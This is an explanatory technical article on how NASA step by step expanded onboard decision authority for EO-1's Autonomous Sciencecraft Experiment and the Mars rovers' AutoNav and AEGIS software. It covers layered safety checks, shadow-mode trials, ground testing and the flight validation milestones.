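# How onboard decision authority was expanded step by step on EO-1 and the Mars rovers

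## Background: who decides when a spacecraft is out of contact

Onboard decision authority is permission for software on a spacecraft to choose and carry out an action without a person approving it first. NASA has gradually granted it to three systems. The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment (ASE), on the satellite Earth Observing-1 (EO-1), examined the satellite's latest pictures and decided which to keep and what to photograph next. AutoNav, a family of driving programs on the Mars rovers, picks a safe path toward a goal set by people on Earth. AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) picks the rocks at which a rover points a camera or a laser. People on Earth had made all these decisions before and could have continued to do so, but this would have lost a modest amount of time for a satellite orbiting Earth and much more for a rover on another planet.

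### How people command a spacecraft

A spacecraft out of contact normally carries out a plan that people finished some time earlier. ASE's engineers set out the usual procedure in JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* (JPL is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the NASA centre in California that also runs the Mars rovers):

1. People on the ground work out a sequence of activities covering several days.
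2. They send it up by radio (the uplink).
3. The spacecraft runs the sequence, and its instruments collect data.
4. It sends all the data down (the downlink).
5. People study the data, and what they find affects what they ask for next.
6. They start again.

For EO-1, scientists chose their scenes 7 to 14 days before the satellite would fly over them. Operators then built the low-level commands, which took much labour and specialist knowledge. They changed a finished plan only in extreme circumstances. If a picture showed fresh lava, it took days to get a second one. JPL put the reaction time at several days under this procedure and several hours with ASE.

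### Waiting for contact

The EO-1 team gives inconsistent figures for how often operators could contact the satellite. JPL gives approximately five ten-minute contacts a day in one passage and one contact every three hours, or eight a day, in another. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) also gives eight ten-minute opportunities a day, as typical of a satellite in such an orbit, and counts about 50 contacts in a week of operations. The higher figures may include opportunities that the team did not use. By these figures, operators had 50 to 80 minutes of contact out of the 1,440 minutes in a day.

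According to NASA's *Mars Relay Network*, a radio signal takes between about 3 and 22.4 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits, so a question and its answer take 6 to 45 minutes. That delay alone rules out steering a rover by joystick, but waiting for a chance to communicate takes longer. A rover has no line of sight to Earth for about 12 hours of each day, and it sends its science data through orbiters, which pass overhead at predicted times. In 2026 the European Trace Gas Orbiter handles two to four relay passes a day, NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter one to three, and the old Mars Odyssey one at most. Mars Express is a backup. A fifth orbiter, MAVEN, stopped communicating in December 2025, and NASA gave up on it the following June.

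*A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical day for the rover Curiosity. The rover receives new commands in the Martian morning, makes some observations, drives, photographs the place where it has stopped, and transmits to an orbiter passing overhead in the afternoon. The team calls that pass "decisional" if its data reach Earth before the next planning shift begins. A decisional pass matters far more to planners than the other passes, because anything the rover does afterwards comes too late to affect the next plan.

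This works when the clocks on the two planets are in step, which they mostly are not. A sol (a Martian day) lasts about 24 hours and 40 minutes, so a pass at a fixed hour on Mars arrives some 40 minutes later on Earth each day. Curiosity's team works mainly during the day on Earth, so when the decisional data arrive late in the evening, planning waits until morning. By the time the new commands are ready, the Martian morning has passed and the team has to wait for the next one. For the sol in between, the planners avoid anything that would change the rover's situation much, especially driving, because they would then have to write the following plan for a place they had not seen. They call such sols "restricted". *Calculation of Operations Efficiency Factors for Mars Surface Missions* (2014) reports that 41 per cent of Curiosity's sols were restricted at the time of the study.

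Gaines and colleagues went through three stretches of the mission sol by sol. In one, a 19-sol survey of an outcrop called Pahrump Hills, eight sols directly advanced the survey. Another five achieved little because the rover had driven and nobody on Earth yet had the pictures from its new position. They estimated that the rover had enough spare energy and waking time for 72 more hours of survey work, which is a lot of idle time for a machine that will eventually wear out. The figure should not be taken as typical of the whole mission, because their project was to develop technology for raising productivity and they picked campaigns heavy in driving and remote observation.

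EO-1, by contrast, could have continued under ground planning indefinitely, although that planning was slow to follow up eruptions and floods and used radio time to send pictures of cloud. Chien and colleagues record that the satellite had surpassed all its original technology goals when it entered its extended mission in January 2002. The first piece of ASE, a cloud detector, did not run on board until March 2003. EO-1's managers gave software decision authority because they wanted to find out whether this could be done safely and whether it would be worthwhile. Necessity was a larger part of the reason on Mars.

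### The five spacecraft

NASA launched EO-1 on 21 November 2000 into an orbit 705 kilometres up, to test a new generation of instruments for imaging land. Hyperion, the instrument that matters for ASE, is a camera that records 220 bands of visible and infrared light in a strip about 7.5 kilometres wide. The mission cost over $100 million.

Spirit and Opportunity, the twin Mars Exploration Rovers, landed in 2004. According to JPL's *The Mars Relay Network Connects Us to NASA's Martian Explorers*, orbiters have relayed their science data to Earth since then. Both rovers drove with an early version of AutoNav, and Opportunity received AEGIS in 2009.

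Curiosity, the rover of the Mars Science Laboratory mission, landed in Gale Crater in August 2012. Its ChemCam instrument fires a laser at rocks up to seven metres away and measures their chemistry from the light of the flash. The AEGIS software has chosen some of ChemCam's targets since 2016. Francis and Estlin (2018) explain in *Automating Science on Mars* that AEGIS could use the hours after a drive. Scientists could not aim the laser at rocks they had not yet seen, so the rover had spent that time on panoramas, pictures of the sky and other work that needs no careful pointing.

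Perseverance landed in Jezero Crater on 18 February 2021 to collect rock samples. By September 2024 it had taken 28 samples and driven 30 kilometres, and AutoNav chose the route for most of that distance (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025, *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*).

### Fault protection, testbeds and readiness levels

All three systems had fault protection as a backup. This independent flight software detects dangerous states and puts the spacecraft into a safe one. On EO-1, it would switch off an instrument that had stayed on too long, and it would put the whole satellite into a safe state if the instrument covers were open while the satellite pointed near the Sun. ASE's commands entered the flight software at the same level as commands from the ground, so fault protection was the last check on both.

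The safe state is called safe mode. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which writes engineering standards for Europe's space missions, requires a spacecraft in this mode to keep its radio link with the ground open and to survive without contact for a set number of days (ECSS, 2025). For deep-space missions, it recommends at least ten days more than the longest period in which the Sun blocks the link. Only people may start the recovery. Safe mode therefore returns every open decision to the ground, but the spacecraft can't do its planned work in the meantime. A rover can usually respond less drastically, by just stopping. Perseverance, for example, breaks off a drive when the current in a steering motor stays too high for a couple of seconds, and people investigate afterwards.

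Before sending software to a spacecraft, engineers try it on testbeds, which are copies or simulations of the spacecraft's computer and hardware on the ground. EO-1's testbeds ranged from ordinary workstations, which ran fast but could not reproduce the satellite's timing, to three machines that ran the real flight software on the same 12-megahertz processor as the satellite. Even those three used a simulator in place of the science instruments. JPL keeps a complete copy of Curiosity on Earth, and AEGIS's engineers used it to confirm that the software would not aim the laser at the rover itself or point ChemCam's telescope too close to the Sun.

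NASA rates how mature a technology is on a scale of technology readiness levels that ends at 9. For ASE, JPL defined level 4 as running on workstations, level 5 as running on a laboratory computer with a real-time operating system, and level 6 as running on the flight testbed. Level 7 required each of four tasks to succeed once on the satellite: taking a picture, sending data down, editing data on board, and choosing a new target after analysing a picture. Level 8 required five successes at each task, and level 9 required full-time use. These levels show where the software had worked and roughly how often, but not how much people allowed it to decide.

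### What counts as decision authority

Onboard decision authority differs from automation, which is the execution of a fixed script. Curiosity's daily plan runs with nobody watching, and a master sequence cuts off any block of activity that overruns, but people wrote every step and cut-off in advance. Fault protection is similar to automation, since engineers set both the threshold and the response, and ECSS requires the resulting configuration to be deterministic. The border is not perfectly sharp, but a fair test is whether the people who sent the commands could have named the action that followed. By this test AutoNav does make decisions, because its operators know where they want the rover to end up but cannot say which side of a given rock it will pass.

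Capability is what software can do, whether or not it is allowed to. AEGIS could already find and rank rocks when it arrived on Curiosity, but Francis and Estlin describe months of trials in which its team let it act on its selections step by step, ending with use of the laser. The distinction between capability and authority also affects how to read published figures. Verma and colleagues report that Perseverance covered over 90 per cent of its distance autonomously. That figure is correct, but it includes about 15 per cent that the rover drove while its software mapped the terrain without using the map to judge whether the way ahead was safe. AutoNav had authority over the path, meaning it was allowed to steer around hazards, for about 75 per cent of the distance.

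Authority also comes in sizes. Five measures help in comparing them:

1. Which choices the software may make. AEGIS selects a rock, but scientists tell it what sort of rock to prefer.
2. How costly an error would be. A dull rock wastes a few laser pulses, whereas a pulse that hit the rover could damage it.
3. Whether anyone can undo the error. EO-1 could photograph a frozen lake on a later orbit if it missed the first chance. An eruption might be over by then.
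4. How long the software acts before a person looks at the results. For EO-1 this could be a few hours. On Mars a single plan may cover two or three sols, as it often does over a weekend.
5. Who can withdraw permission, and how easily. Perseverance's operators decide how much freedom AutoNav gets when they choose the mode for a drive, so to take that freedom away they need only choose another mode.

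ECSS has its own four-level scale for how a spacecraft executes its mission. At E1, people control operations in real time and the spacecraft stores a few commands for safety. At E2, it runs a schedule that people have prepared, which is the conventional cycle described above. At E3, it adapts by responding to events with onboard procedures. At E4, it receives goals and re-plans to meet them.

The standard is European and the missions are NASA's, so the scale is used here only for comparison. ASE clearly fits E4. AutoNav is harder to classify. It works toward a goal and revises its route as new rocks come into view, which looks like E4, but the drive is one block in a day that otherwise runs at E2, and a single level for the whole mission would hide that difference. The levels also don't reflect what is at stake, so software that could choose only among cloud-free pictures would share E4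 with software that could choose when to fire a main engine. Other parts of the ECSS standard partly address these gaps. Mission-critical functions need two separate commands, one to arm and one to execute. People on the ground must be able to switch each autonomous function on or off individually, and in normal operation a function they have switched off must stay off until they switch it on again.

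Two invented cases test the limits of the definition. In the first, a rover carries software that may veto a path drawn by people but may not choose another. This is decision authority, since stopping is an action and nobody approved that particular stop, but it is only a small amount. A needless veto ends the day's drive, which people can order again on the next sol. If the software fails to object to a bad path, the rover follows a route that people had approved. The danger grows if people start to draw riskier paths because they count on the veto, since more then depends on the software than its permissions suggest. Perseverance has a driving mode much like this, called GUARDED, which stops before a predicted hazard and cannot go around it. Its operators used this mode for only 180 metres in the first 1,265 sols, against more than 22 kilometres in the mode that may steer around obstacles.

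In the second case, a satellite carries software that may delete data but may not move the spacecraft. Nobody can reverse a deletion, although this seems the more modest grant of authority because the software's decisions cannot endanger the satellite and a list of its permitted commands would have only one entry. Deletions would also be frequent if the rule were to discard cloudy pictures, since JPL estimates that cloud hides over half of the Earth's surface in the middle latitudes at any moment. The fourth measure is also hard to apply, because a person who looks at the results a few hours later sees only the pictures the software kept. To judge the deleted ones, that person has only whatever record the software made of its reasons, and if the cloud detector was wrong, the record will be wrong in the same way.

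## The limits placed around the planner on EO-1

An envelope is the set of limits on places, times, commands and resources within which software may make its own decisions. ASE's envelope was narrow. The software could photograph only places people had listed, during periods they had set aside for it, and other software on the satellite could reject its commands.

ASE added three kinds of program to EO-1's existing flight software. Science detectors examined new pictures. CASPER, the planner, turned requests for pictures into a schedule. SCL (Spacecraft Command Language) turned each item in the schedule into commands and checked them before passing them to the flight software. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues give two reasons for this layering in *The EO-1 Autonomous Science Agent*. One is speed, since CASPER took tens of minutes to make a plan, SCL had to respond within seconds, and the flight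 software had to be faster still. The other is safety, since engineers could write the same safety rule into several layers so that one layer might stop a mistake made in another.

### From hot pixels to a new picture

In a May 2004 flight test, the first target was a night view of Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica. JPL's log lists two possible follow-ups, another picture of Erebus or one of the Italian volcano Stromboli. The choice depended on what an onboard heat detector found in the first picture.

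Before a run like this, people sent up the first target, the possible follow-ups and the name of the detector to use. CASPER scheduled the first picture, along with the satellite's turn toward the target, the instrument calibrations before and after the picture, and the turn back to face straight down. The instruments then sent over 20 gigabits of data to the solid-state recorder. This was far too much for the processor to examine, so ASE copied only 12 of Hyperion's 220 bands, covering about 30 kilometres of the strip, into working memory. The cloud detector used six of the 12, and the choice of the other six depended on what the scientists were looking for.

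The heat detector compared the infrared brightness of each pixel with fixed thresholds, using separate versions for day and night pictures. According to Chien and colleagues, an active volcano typically produced 5 to 30 hot pixels in a picture of 256 by 1,024 pixels, or at most about one pixel in 9,000. The software compared this count with the count from an earlier picture of the same place. Similarly simple arithmetic was used in a flood detector from the University of Arizona and in a detector from Arizona State University that distinguished snow, water, ice and land. The detectors had to be simple because the processor was slow. One drawback of this simplicity was that cloud or heavy smoke could make the flood detector fail in ground tests.

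If the count showed new volcanic activity, the science software sent CASPER a new goal of photographing the volcano again. If not, the software could discard the picture and request another target. CASPER looked up when the satellite would next pass over the target and fitted the new picture into the schedule. SCL expanded each scheduled activity into a script of commands. Before issuing a command, SCL checked that the equipment was in the right state, that the command would not pull the supply voltage too low, and that the battery would keep a safe margin. The flight software then carried out the command.

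ASE had little freedom. It decided which pictures to take, but people knew all the possibilities in advance because they had to load the follow-up scene before the detector ran. The scientists would have liked to order pictures on the next five passes, or on every pass until the eruption stopped. JPL explains that a pass time predicted two weeks ahead could be wrong by a couple of seconds, which matters when a scene lasts about eight seconds. Every possible follow-up also needed a place in a schedule shared with ground contacts. If there was no room, planners kept the first picture and cancelled the detector.

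### How CASPER repaired a schedule

CASPER used a method called iterative repair. It started from a schedule that broke some of the rules and fixed one violation (a "conflict") at a time until none remained. Tran, Chien and colleagues illustrate the method in *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning* with a set of observations that need more space than the recorder has.

Suppose the recorder has 30 gigabits free on Monday morning. Observation A, at 10:00, needs 20 gigabits, and so does observation B, at 13:00. At 15:00 the satellite will send its data to the ground and clear the recorder. CASPER proceeds as follows:

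1. It adds up the storage. After A there are 10 gigabits left, so B would overfill the recorder by 10 gigabits, and CASPER records a conflict starting at 13:00.
2. It lists the repairs that suit this kind of conflict. It can add an activity that frees storage, such as an earlier downlink, or it can remove an observation or move one.
3. It picks one of these, say moving an observation, and then picks which observation to move, say B.
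4. It looks for a new time. B is a picture of a particular place, so it can't simply slide to 15:30. The next pass over that place is on Wednesday, and CASPER puts B there.
5. It checks the whole schedule again. If B now clashes with a ground contact on Wednesday, that is a new conflict, and CASPER returns to the second step.

CASPER could have deleted B at the third step instead, which would also have produced a schedule without conflicts, but with one picture fewer. Weighted rules of thumb guided such choices, and nothing guaranteed the best result. To shrink the program for the satellite, Tran and colleagues had removed the parts that search by backtracking and that improve a schedule according to stated preferences, leaving a program for finding a schedule that broke no rules.

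The satellite's computer restricted CASPER further. One observation involved about 78 separate activities, and a normal week had over 100 observations. Chien and colleagues estimated that a fully detailed plan for the week would take 224 megabytes of memory, but CASPER had only 32. It therefore planned in detail only about six hours ahead and kept a rough outline for the rest of the week. It also ignored any new goal due to start within 40 minutes, because it might not have had time to resolve the conflicts the goal caused.

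Plans also went wrong once they were running. The instruments often recorded several seconds longer than planned and used extra storage. CASPER then replaced its predicted free storage with the measured value and, if this produced a conflict, began repairing the plan again.

### Limits outside the planner

EO-1 had two identical processors, a main one for the satellite's commands and data and another for its recorder. ASE ran on the recorder's processor and could use about half its capacity. If ASE crashed or overwrote memory, the main processor would keep working, and operators could remove ASE by resetting the recorder's processor, which then restarted with its original software. They did this after each of the early flight tests. The separation protected the recorder less well, and in November 2003 ASE's use of the processor helped cause the recorder to shut down in the middle of a test.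 The separation also didn't protect against bad commands, since ASE could send commands to equipment all over the satellite.

In the original experiment, ASE acted only in scheduled windows. In *Validating the Autonomous Science Agent*, Chien, Cichy and colleagues describe test cases that each covered seven days and contained several windows, each allowing one or more observations. Between windows, the satellite followed commands planned on the ground. This schedule limited how long a mistake could last, but it also meant that the equipment might be in a state ASE didn't expect when a window opened. The team therefore ran simulations that varied 22 features of the satellite's starting condition, including the positions of the instrument covers. From January 2005, ASE ran around the clock.

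CASPER could photograph only places listed in a table sent up from the ground, because it couldn't calculate for itself when EO-1 would pass over a target or how the spacecraft would have to point. People on the ground did those calculations for each target of interest.

The ground team also kept control of the momentum of the reaction wheels, which are spinning wheels that turn a satellite by speeding up or slowing down. According to JPL, managing this momentum was too complicated to hand over because EO-1 had three wheels instead of the usual four. CASPER's input for each test did, however, include steps to adjust the wheels before and after a turn. The ground team appears to have kept control of orbit maintenance too. The activities that JPL lists for the test runs are turns, pictures, calibrations, analysis and downlinks, with no engine burns.

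All of ASE's commands had to pass through software called the bridge, which translated them into the form that the flight software used. Operators could tell the bridge to block every command from ASE, or to shut down part or all of it. They could also use the bridge to switch ASE between active control and shadow operation, in which ASE ran on real data but its commands had no effect. Operators could therefore withdraw permission easily, but only while in contact with the satellite. Contacts were short, and Tran and colleagues mention that the control centre had staff for only 12 hours a day. The bridge did not check whether commands were sensible, so if CASPER made a bad plan just after a contact, the bridge would pass on the commands until someone told it to stop.

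Fault protection was the layer beneath all these checks. It could put an endangered satellite into its safe state and reject a dangerous command from any source. If power fell too low, it would switch off the science instruments and turn the satellite to collect as much sunlight as possible. Chien and colleagues put so many checks above it because, as they write in the validation paper, it was "not foolproof", and they wanted ASE to avoid hazardous situations even where they expected fault protection to save the satellite.

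### Two hazards and four lines of defence

Specialists in each part of the satellite, such as power, navigation and the recorder, studied the commands that ASE would issue and listed what could go wrong. For each hazard, the team considered what safeguards operations staff, CASPER, SCL and the flight software could each provide. It built every safeguard it could with reasonable effort. The validation paper gives the results for two hazards.

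The first was that an instrument could overheat if left on too long. Hyperion could safely stay on for 19 minutes and the Advanced Land Imager, EO-1's other main camera, for 60. Operations staff checked that an "off" command followed each "on" command within the limit. CASPER could not schedule an observation without including both commands, spaced within the limit. SCL timed the instrument and issued an "off" command if the time ran out. If all of that failed, fault protection shut the instrument down.

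The second risk was sunlight entering an open instrument. Operations staff checked which way the satellite would be facing whenever the covers were open. CASPER scheduled turns only while the covers were closed, so that the instruments would be pointing at the Earth when the covers were open. SCL blocked any script for a turn while they were open. As a last resort, fault protection put the satellite into its safe state.

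Staff and CASPER checked a plan before it ran, while SCL and the flight software responded to the measured state of the satellite. Both kinds of check were useful, because a sound plan may still fail if a cover jams. The staff's check was weakest when ASE was exercising its authority. If CASPER changed the schedule between contacts, nobody on the ground could inspect the new commands before they ran. Staff could only check the goals they had sent up beforehand and read the telemetry (the satellite's reports on its own condition) afterwards. A plan made on board therefore had effectively three checks, those by CASPER, SCL and the flight software.

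### How independent the layers were

Three lines of defence are much stronger than one if they fail for different reasons. CASPER and SCL could fail for the same reason, because the team generated some of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model, its description of the satellite's equipment and rules. If an activity in the model needed a certain amount of storage, a program wrote an SCL check that the storage was free. For example, the model counted the files that each recording would add to the recorder, which could hold 63, and the program wrote an SCL check that the total would not exceed 63.

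A generated check could catch problems such as a change in the satellite since CASPER made its plan, or a mistake by CASPER in applying its own rules. However, it could not catch an error in the rules themselves. If the correct limit had been 60 files and someone had typed 63, CASPER would have planned for 63 and SCL would have approved the plan.

The validation paper's example of calibrating Hyperion shows how hard such an error could be to spot. According to the text and the programmers' comments, the instrument's cover must be open, but the CASPER model and the SCL check generated from it both require a closed cover. The code may well be right, because the flight test log includes a "dark" calibration, for which a closed cover makes sense. But if the comments were right, SCL would have enforced the wrong cover position.

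Some invented figures show how much shared errors matter. Suppose that one CASPER plan in 100 breaks a safety rule, and that SCL misses one violation in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, one plan in 10,000 breaks a rule and gets past SCL. Now suppose that a tenth of CASPER's violations come from errors in its model that SCL's checks repeat. SCL misses all of those, so about one plan in 900 gets through, roughly eleven times as many as when the failures were unrelated.

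*The EO-1 Autonomous Science Agent* acknowledges that CASPER and SCL used separate models and that a single one would have been easier to validate. Two models written by hand can disagree, and engineers have to check both. A single model needs checking only once, but any error left in it affects everything that relies on it. ASE was somewhere in between, with separate models but some checks copied from one to the other. The team partly made up for this by comparing CASPER's command sequences with those operators had sent for the same pictures, since a difference might reveal a rule that the model lacked.

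Fault protection was more independent because its rules were part of EO-1's flight software and did not come from ASE's models. The modellers read its documentation, reasoning that an acceptable plan should never trigger a fault monitor, but a mistake in their models could not change what the monitors did. For the two hazards in the analysis, fault protection was the onboard layer most likely to stop a mistake that CASPER and SCL shared.

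SCL also had the weakness that it sometimes lacked up-to-date information. In principle, it checked before each command that the conditions were right, afterwards that the equipment had received the command, and later that the command had had the intended effect. But the satellite's subsystems reported their condition only every one to eight seconds, and some commands could not wait that long. So JPL's engineers left out several checks on time-critical commands, and they admit that SCL then lost its ability to issue "safe" commands and worked much like the satellite's original command sequences. However, operators had prepared those sequences in advance, whereas CASPER might have written the new one an hour earlier.

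One of the remaining checks failed in August 2004, when SCL stopped the recorder a couple of seconds before the instruments had finished collecting data. SCL had a rule against this, but the two commands were so close together that its record of the instruments' state was out of date. The engineers fixed the problem in CASPER by scheduling the second command later.

The layers worked as intended in June 2005. While sorting out two overlapping scenes, CASPER scheduled a command to open the instrument covers without one to close them. The satellite would have made its next turn with the covers open, which could have exposed the instrument to the Sun. SCL's script for the turn detected that they were open and closed them before turning the satellite. CASPER had repaired the schedule incorrectly, but the rule that covers must be closed during a turn was correct, so SCL could catch the violation.

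### What the envelope left unprotected

Chien and colleagues define the software's safety as the health and continued operation of the spacecraft. The envelope fits that definition closely because its checks cover the things that could damage a satellite: heat, sunlight, voltage, battery charge and the state of the equipment.

The definition does not cover lost pictures, and the envelope did little to prevent them. SCL and fault protection examined the commands that reached them, but an observation that CASPER deleted produced no commands. An empty schedule would have passed every safety check on board. In February 2005, a fault in CASPER's scheduling made it delete every scene in its plan. EO-1 lost 11 scenes before operators noticed that no pictures were arriving and stopped the software. JPL valued a scene at $1,000, the low end of what customers paid, so the loss came to about $11,000.

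It was reasonable to guard much more heavily against losing the satellite than against losing a picture, since many pictures can be taken again. But the price list is a poor guide to the value of the pictures ASE was meant to get. No lower layer checked the science detectors' conclusions. If smoke hid the water in a picture of a flood, the detector could report no flooding, and ASE could discard the picture and move on to another target without breaking any safety rule.

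## Trial before control: how EO-1 tested its software in flight

In their cloud tests on EO-1, ASE's engineers scheduled a dummy activity in place of the deletion, because nobody could check a picture that had been deleted. CASPER scheduled the picture, the satellite took it, and the cloud detector decided whether to keep it. If the decision was to delete, the dummy activity ran and had no effect. The satellite sent the picture to Earth with a record of the decision, so people could compare the two.

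This is shadow operation, in which software runs on real inputs and its decisions are recorded but not carried out. The dummy deletion was the clearest example on EO-1. Most of ASE's other flight tests briefly gave the software real control of the satellite.

### Shadow operation and similar trials

In ASE's ground tests, a program simulated the satellite and supplied invented reports of its condition. Software can also run on invented inputs in orbit. NASA's *Software enables satellite self-service in space* (2004) describes a trial on EO-1 of Livingstone 2, a program for diagnosing faults. The program had to find simulated failures, so the trial was only indirect evidence of how it would handle real ones. But real faults are rare, and waiting for them in shadow operation could take years.

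In the hours before a flight test, EO-1 usually took several pictures from an ordinary command sequence while CASPER and SCL idled in the background, running with no decisions to make. This could show whether ASE crashed or interfered with the recorder's own software, but not whether CASPER would plan well, because it had nothing to plan.

In a reversible live trial, the software's decisions take effect, but people can restore the earlier arrangement. On EO-1, they could do this by resetting the recorder's processor. The reset removed ASE from the satellite but could not recover a picture that ASE had failed to take.

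A single flight could combine these kinds of trial. In the cloud tests, CASPER actually turned the satellite and operated the camera, while only the deletion ran in shadow mode.

Shadow operation suits deletions because people can still check the pictures the software would have deleted. Suppose a cloud detector running in shadow marks 40 of 100 pictures for deletion. People look at all 100 and find that three of the 40 were clear, so about one deletion in 13 would have been a mistake. If the deletions had been real, people would have received only the other 60 pictures and never seen the three mistakes.

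Shadow operation suits a planner less well, because a planner's later decisions depend on the effects of its earlier ones. If CASPER scheduled a command to open an instrument cover and the command had no effect, the satellite would report that the cover was still closed. CASPER would then start repairing a sound plan, and its later decisions would differ from those it would have made in control. EO-1's operators could run all of ASE in shadow operation, but most of the tests that counted toward its approval were live.

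### Choosing what to test on the ground

The team did most of its testing before ASE controlled anything. JPL lists 38 parameters that the ground tests could vary. Of these, 22 described the satellite's condition and 16 described the requested observations and their timing, such as the length of a scene. Even if each parameter could take only two values, there would be 2^38, or about 275 billion, combinations. A test run took two hours, so one computer would have needed about 63 million years to try them all.

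The team had two months for testing and spent two-thirds of its testing time examining results and repeating earlier tests after software changes. That left time for about 2,400 new runs, which implies about ten computers working at once. The engineers therefore had to pick a tiny sample of the possible cases.

They started from a normal mission. Spacecraft and operations staff named the expected value of each parameter, and the team added four more values: one at each end of the acceptable range and one at each extreme. For the length of a scene, the expected value was 8 seconds and the acceptable range was from 4 to 12. The team then designed several sets of tests:

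- **One change at a time.** Each run gave one parameter an unusual value and left the other 37 as expected. With four unusual values for each parameter and one run in which everything was normal, this made 153 runs. If a run failed, the engineers knew which parameter to look at.
- **Pairs of changes.** There are 703 ways to pick two parameters out of 38, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 17,575 cases. But every run sets all 38 parameters, so it covers one combination for each of the 703 pairs at once. By choosing the runs carefully, the team expected to need fewer than 100. Engineers had used the same method to test the planner in Remote Agent, a NASA experiment that ran on the Deep Space One probe for a few days in 1999.
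- **Random values.** Nearly all the runs in the first two sets contained something unusual, so they were poor evidence about ordinary days. For this set, a program drew each value at random from a bell curve around the expected one, with 95 per cent of values inside the acceptable range. The team also made versions that favoured stranger values.
- **Surprises during a run.** The simulator changed the outcome of an activity, or changed a parameter at an arbitrary moment, to see how ASE coped.

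Programs checked each run for crashes, broken rules and goals that CASPER had failed to achieve. This was a sensible use of 2,400 runs, but it had two obvious gaps. Tests that cover every pair of conditions can still miss a fault that needs three conditions together. Varying the 38 parameters also cannot expose a problem caused by something outside them. For example, the recorder shutdown of November 2003 was partly due to the order in which programs got use of the processor, which was not one of the parameters. Cichy, Chien and colleagues (2004), in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, call their validation methods "informal", which is fair, since testing a sample of cases does not prove that the untested ones are safe.

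The team ran the vast majority of tests on its 12 workstations, which could test CASPER's rules but not the timing of its commands. The nine or ten laboratory computers and the three flight testbeds were much slower to use, so the team could run the most realistic tests least often. Even these tests would pass when they should have failed if the instrument simulator and ASE were built on the same wrong assumption about the satellite.

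According to Chien and colleagues, a new version of ASE typically needed 100 runs of the whole system on workstations. Investigating and fixing problems could raise the number to several hundred, so testing each version took weeks or months.

### The flight steps

ASE went from a single detector to full-time control in a little under two years. The steps below come from JPL's flight log and the milestones Chien and colleagues list.

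| Date | What ran on the satellite | Who made the choices |
|---|---|---|
| March 2003 | The cloud detector | Nobody acted on its result |
| May 2003 | SCL, including a calibration of Hyperion | People |
| July–August 2003 | Plans that CASPER had made on the ground | CASPER, but people could check each plan first |
| October 2003 | CASPER and SCL: a calibration and a downlink | CASPER, within goals set by people |
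| January 2004 | CASPER and SCL: pictures and downlinks | CASPER, within goals set by people |
| February 2004 | CASPER and SCL: pictures of lakes | Software on the ground chose the target |
| March–May 2004 | The whole of ASE | The detectors chose between targets that people had listed |
| September 2004 | The whole of ASE for 100 hours | ASE |
| From January 2005 | The whole of ASE, full time | ASE |

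The March 2003 test was close to pure shadow operation. CASPER was not yet on board, so the detector's result couldn't change what the satellite did next. Sherwood, Chien and colleagues explain in *Operating the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment* that in the May test, the team started SCL on the satellite, tried the bridge and the message logs, and had SCL carry out commands that people had picked.

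In July, the team tested CASPER's plans without giving CASPER any authority. A copy of the planner on the ground scheduled pictures, turns and contacts, and the team sent up the finished plans. The satellite carried out four of them in July and August, for targets that included the Yukon River and a fire in Montana. As in shadow operation, people could see a decision before it took effect, but because the satellite then carried out the plan, the team also learned whether it worked.

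The next step was to move the planner to the satellite. Sending all of ASE over the slow uplink would have taken more than a week, so in August the team tested sending compressed files and unpacking them on board. Then EO-1's ground testbed failed. Until the team could build new ones, it had only a testbed with 32 megabytes of memory, which was too small for the complete software but large enough for CASPER and SCL together, so it went ahead with those two. On 29 October, CASPER planned on board for the first time. Its modest goals were to open and close Hyperion's cover, calibrate the instrument with the cover closed, and send down the data. The first attempt to take a picture, in November, ended in the recorder shutdown. ASE took its first successful picture on 8 January 2004.

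About a week before each flight, the team agreed on a scenario. They ran it several times on the flight testbed, checking that the plan had no conflicts and that the commands were on time and in a safe order. They also recorded how many repairs CASPER made and when each part of the satellite received its commands. After the flight, they compared these figures with those from the flight, investigated every difference, and updated the software where necessary.

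In these rehearsals, the engineers saw CASPER make much the same plans on the ground that it later made in orbit. The trials in orbit were live, because CASPER's commands took effect, but people could have predicted nearly all of those commands. This changed only slightly in February, when a planning program on the ground picked the target using cloud forecasts from a weather satellite and CASPER planned the picture. From March, the choice depended on a picture that nobody had seen yet, so ASE was for the first time making a decision that people could not have predicted.

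To compare a flight with its rehearsal, the engineers needed a record of CASPER's decisions. Chien and colleagues had at most 248 bytes for each of CASPER's regular reports, which they used for the planner's health, the last repair it had made, and any changes in the satellite that it had not predicted. With a series of these reports, engineers could replay a flight on the ground and reproduce CASPER's choices if they could recreate the starting conditions. The reports left out the alternatives CASPER had rejected, which were in log files that operators had to fetch separately.

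### Twenty successes

The ASE team had signed an agreement with its parent project at NASA that defined success for each of the four abilities required for readiness level 8. Five successes at one ability earned a quarter of the total score.

| Ability | What counted as a success | Dates in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data down | ASE plans and carries out a downlink within a week of the request, and the data arrive | 8, 14, 22 (twice) and 29 January |
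| Taking a picture | ASE photographs a given target within two weeks of the request, and the data arrive | 8, 14, 22 (twice) and 29 January |
| Editing data | ASE keeps or discards data according to a detector's result | 25 March, 29 April, 7, 12 and 14 May |
| Choosing a new target | ASE points the instrument according to a detector's result, at least once within 48 hours of the previous picture | 17 March, 29 April, 7, 12 and 14 May |

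JPL's own summary lists 25 March instead of 14 May among the dates for the last ability. The flight log is more convincing, since it records the 25 March change of target as unsuccessful because cloud covered the whole picture, and its running score reaches 100 per cent only on 14 May.

The 20 successes came from 11 flights, because most flights counted toward two abilities. Each January flight, for example, counted once for the picture and once for the downlink. Software problems spoiled two more flights, on 1 and 7 April, so ASE tried to choose a new target on eight flights and succeeded on five. JPL did not require the five successes to be consecutive, so the failures delayed the result but did not reset the count.

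The five successes are good evidence that the process for photographing a second target can work. It depended on a long series of steps, and an error that made it fail every time, such as a command in the wrong format, would have prevented any success.

Five successes provide much less evidence about how often the software will fail. Software that fails one time in five has about a one-in-three chance of succeeding five times in a row. If the successes don't have to be consecutive, it is almost certain to reach five eventually.

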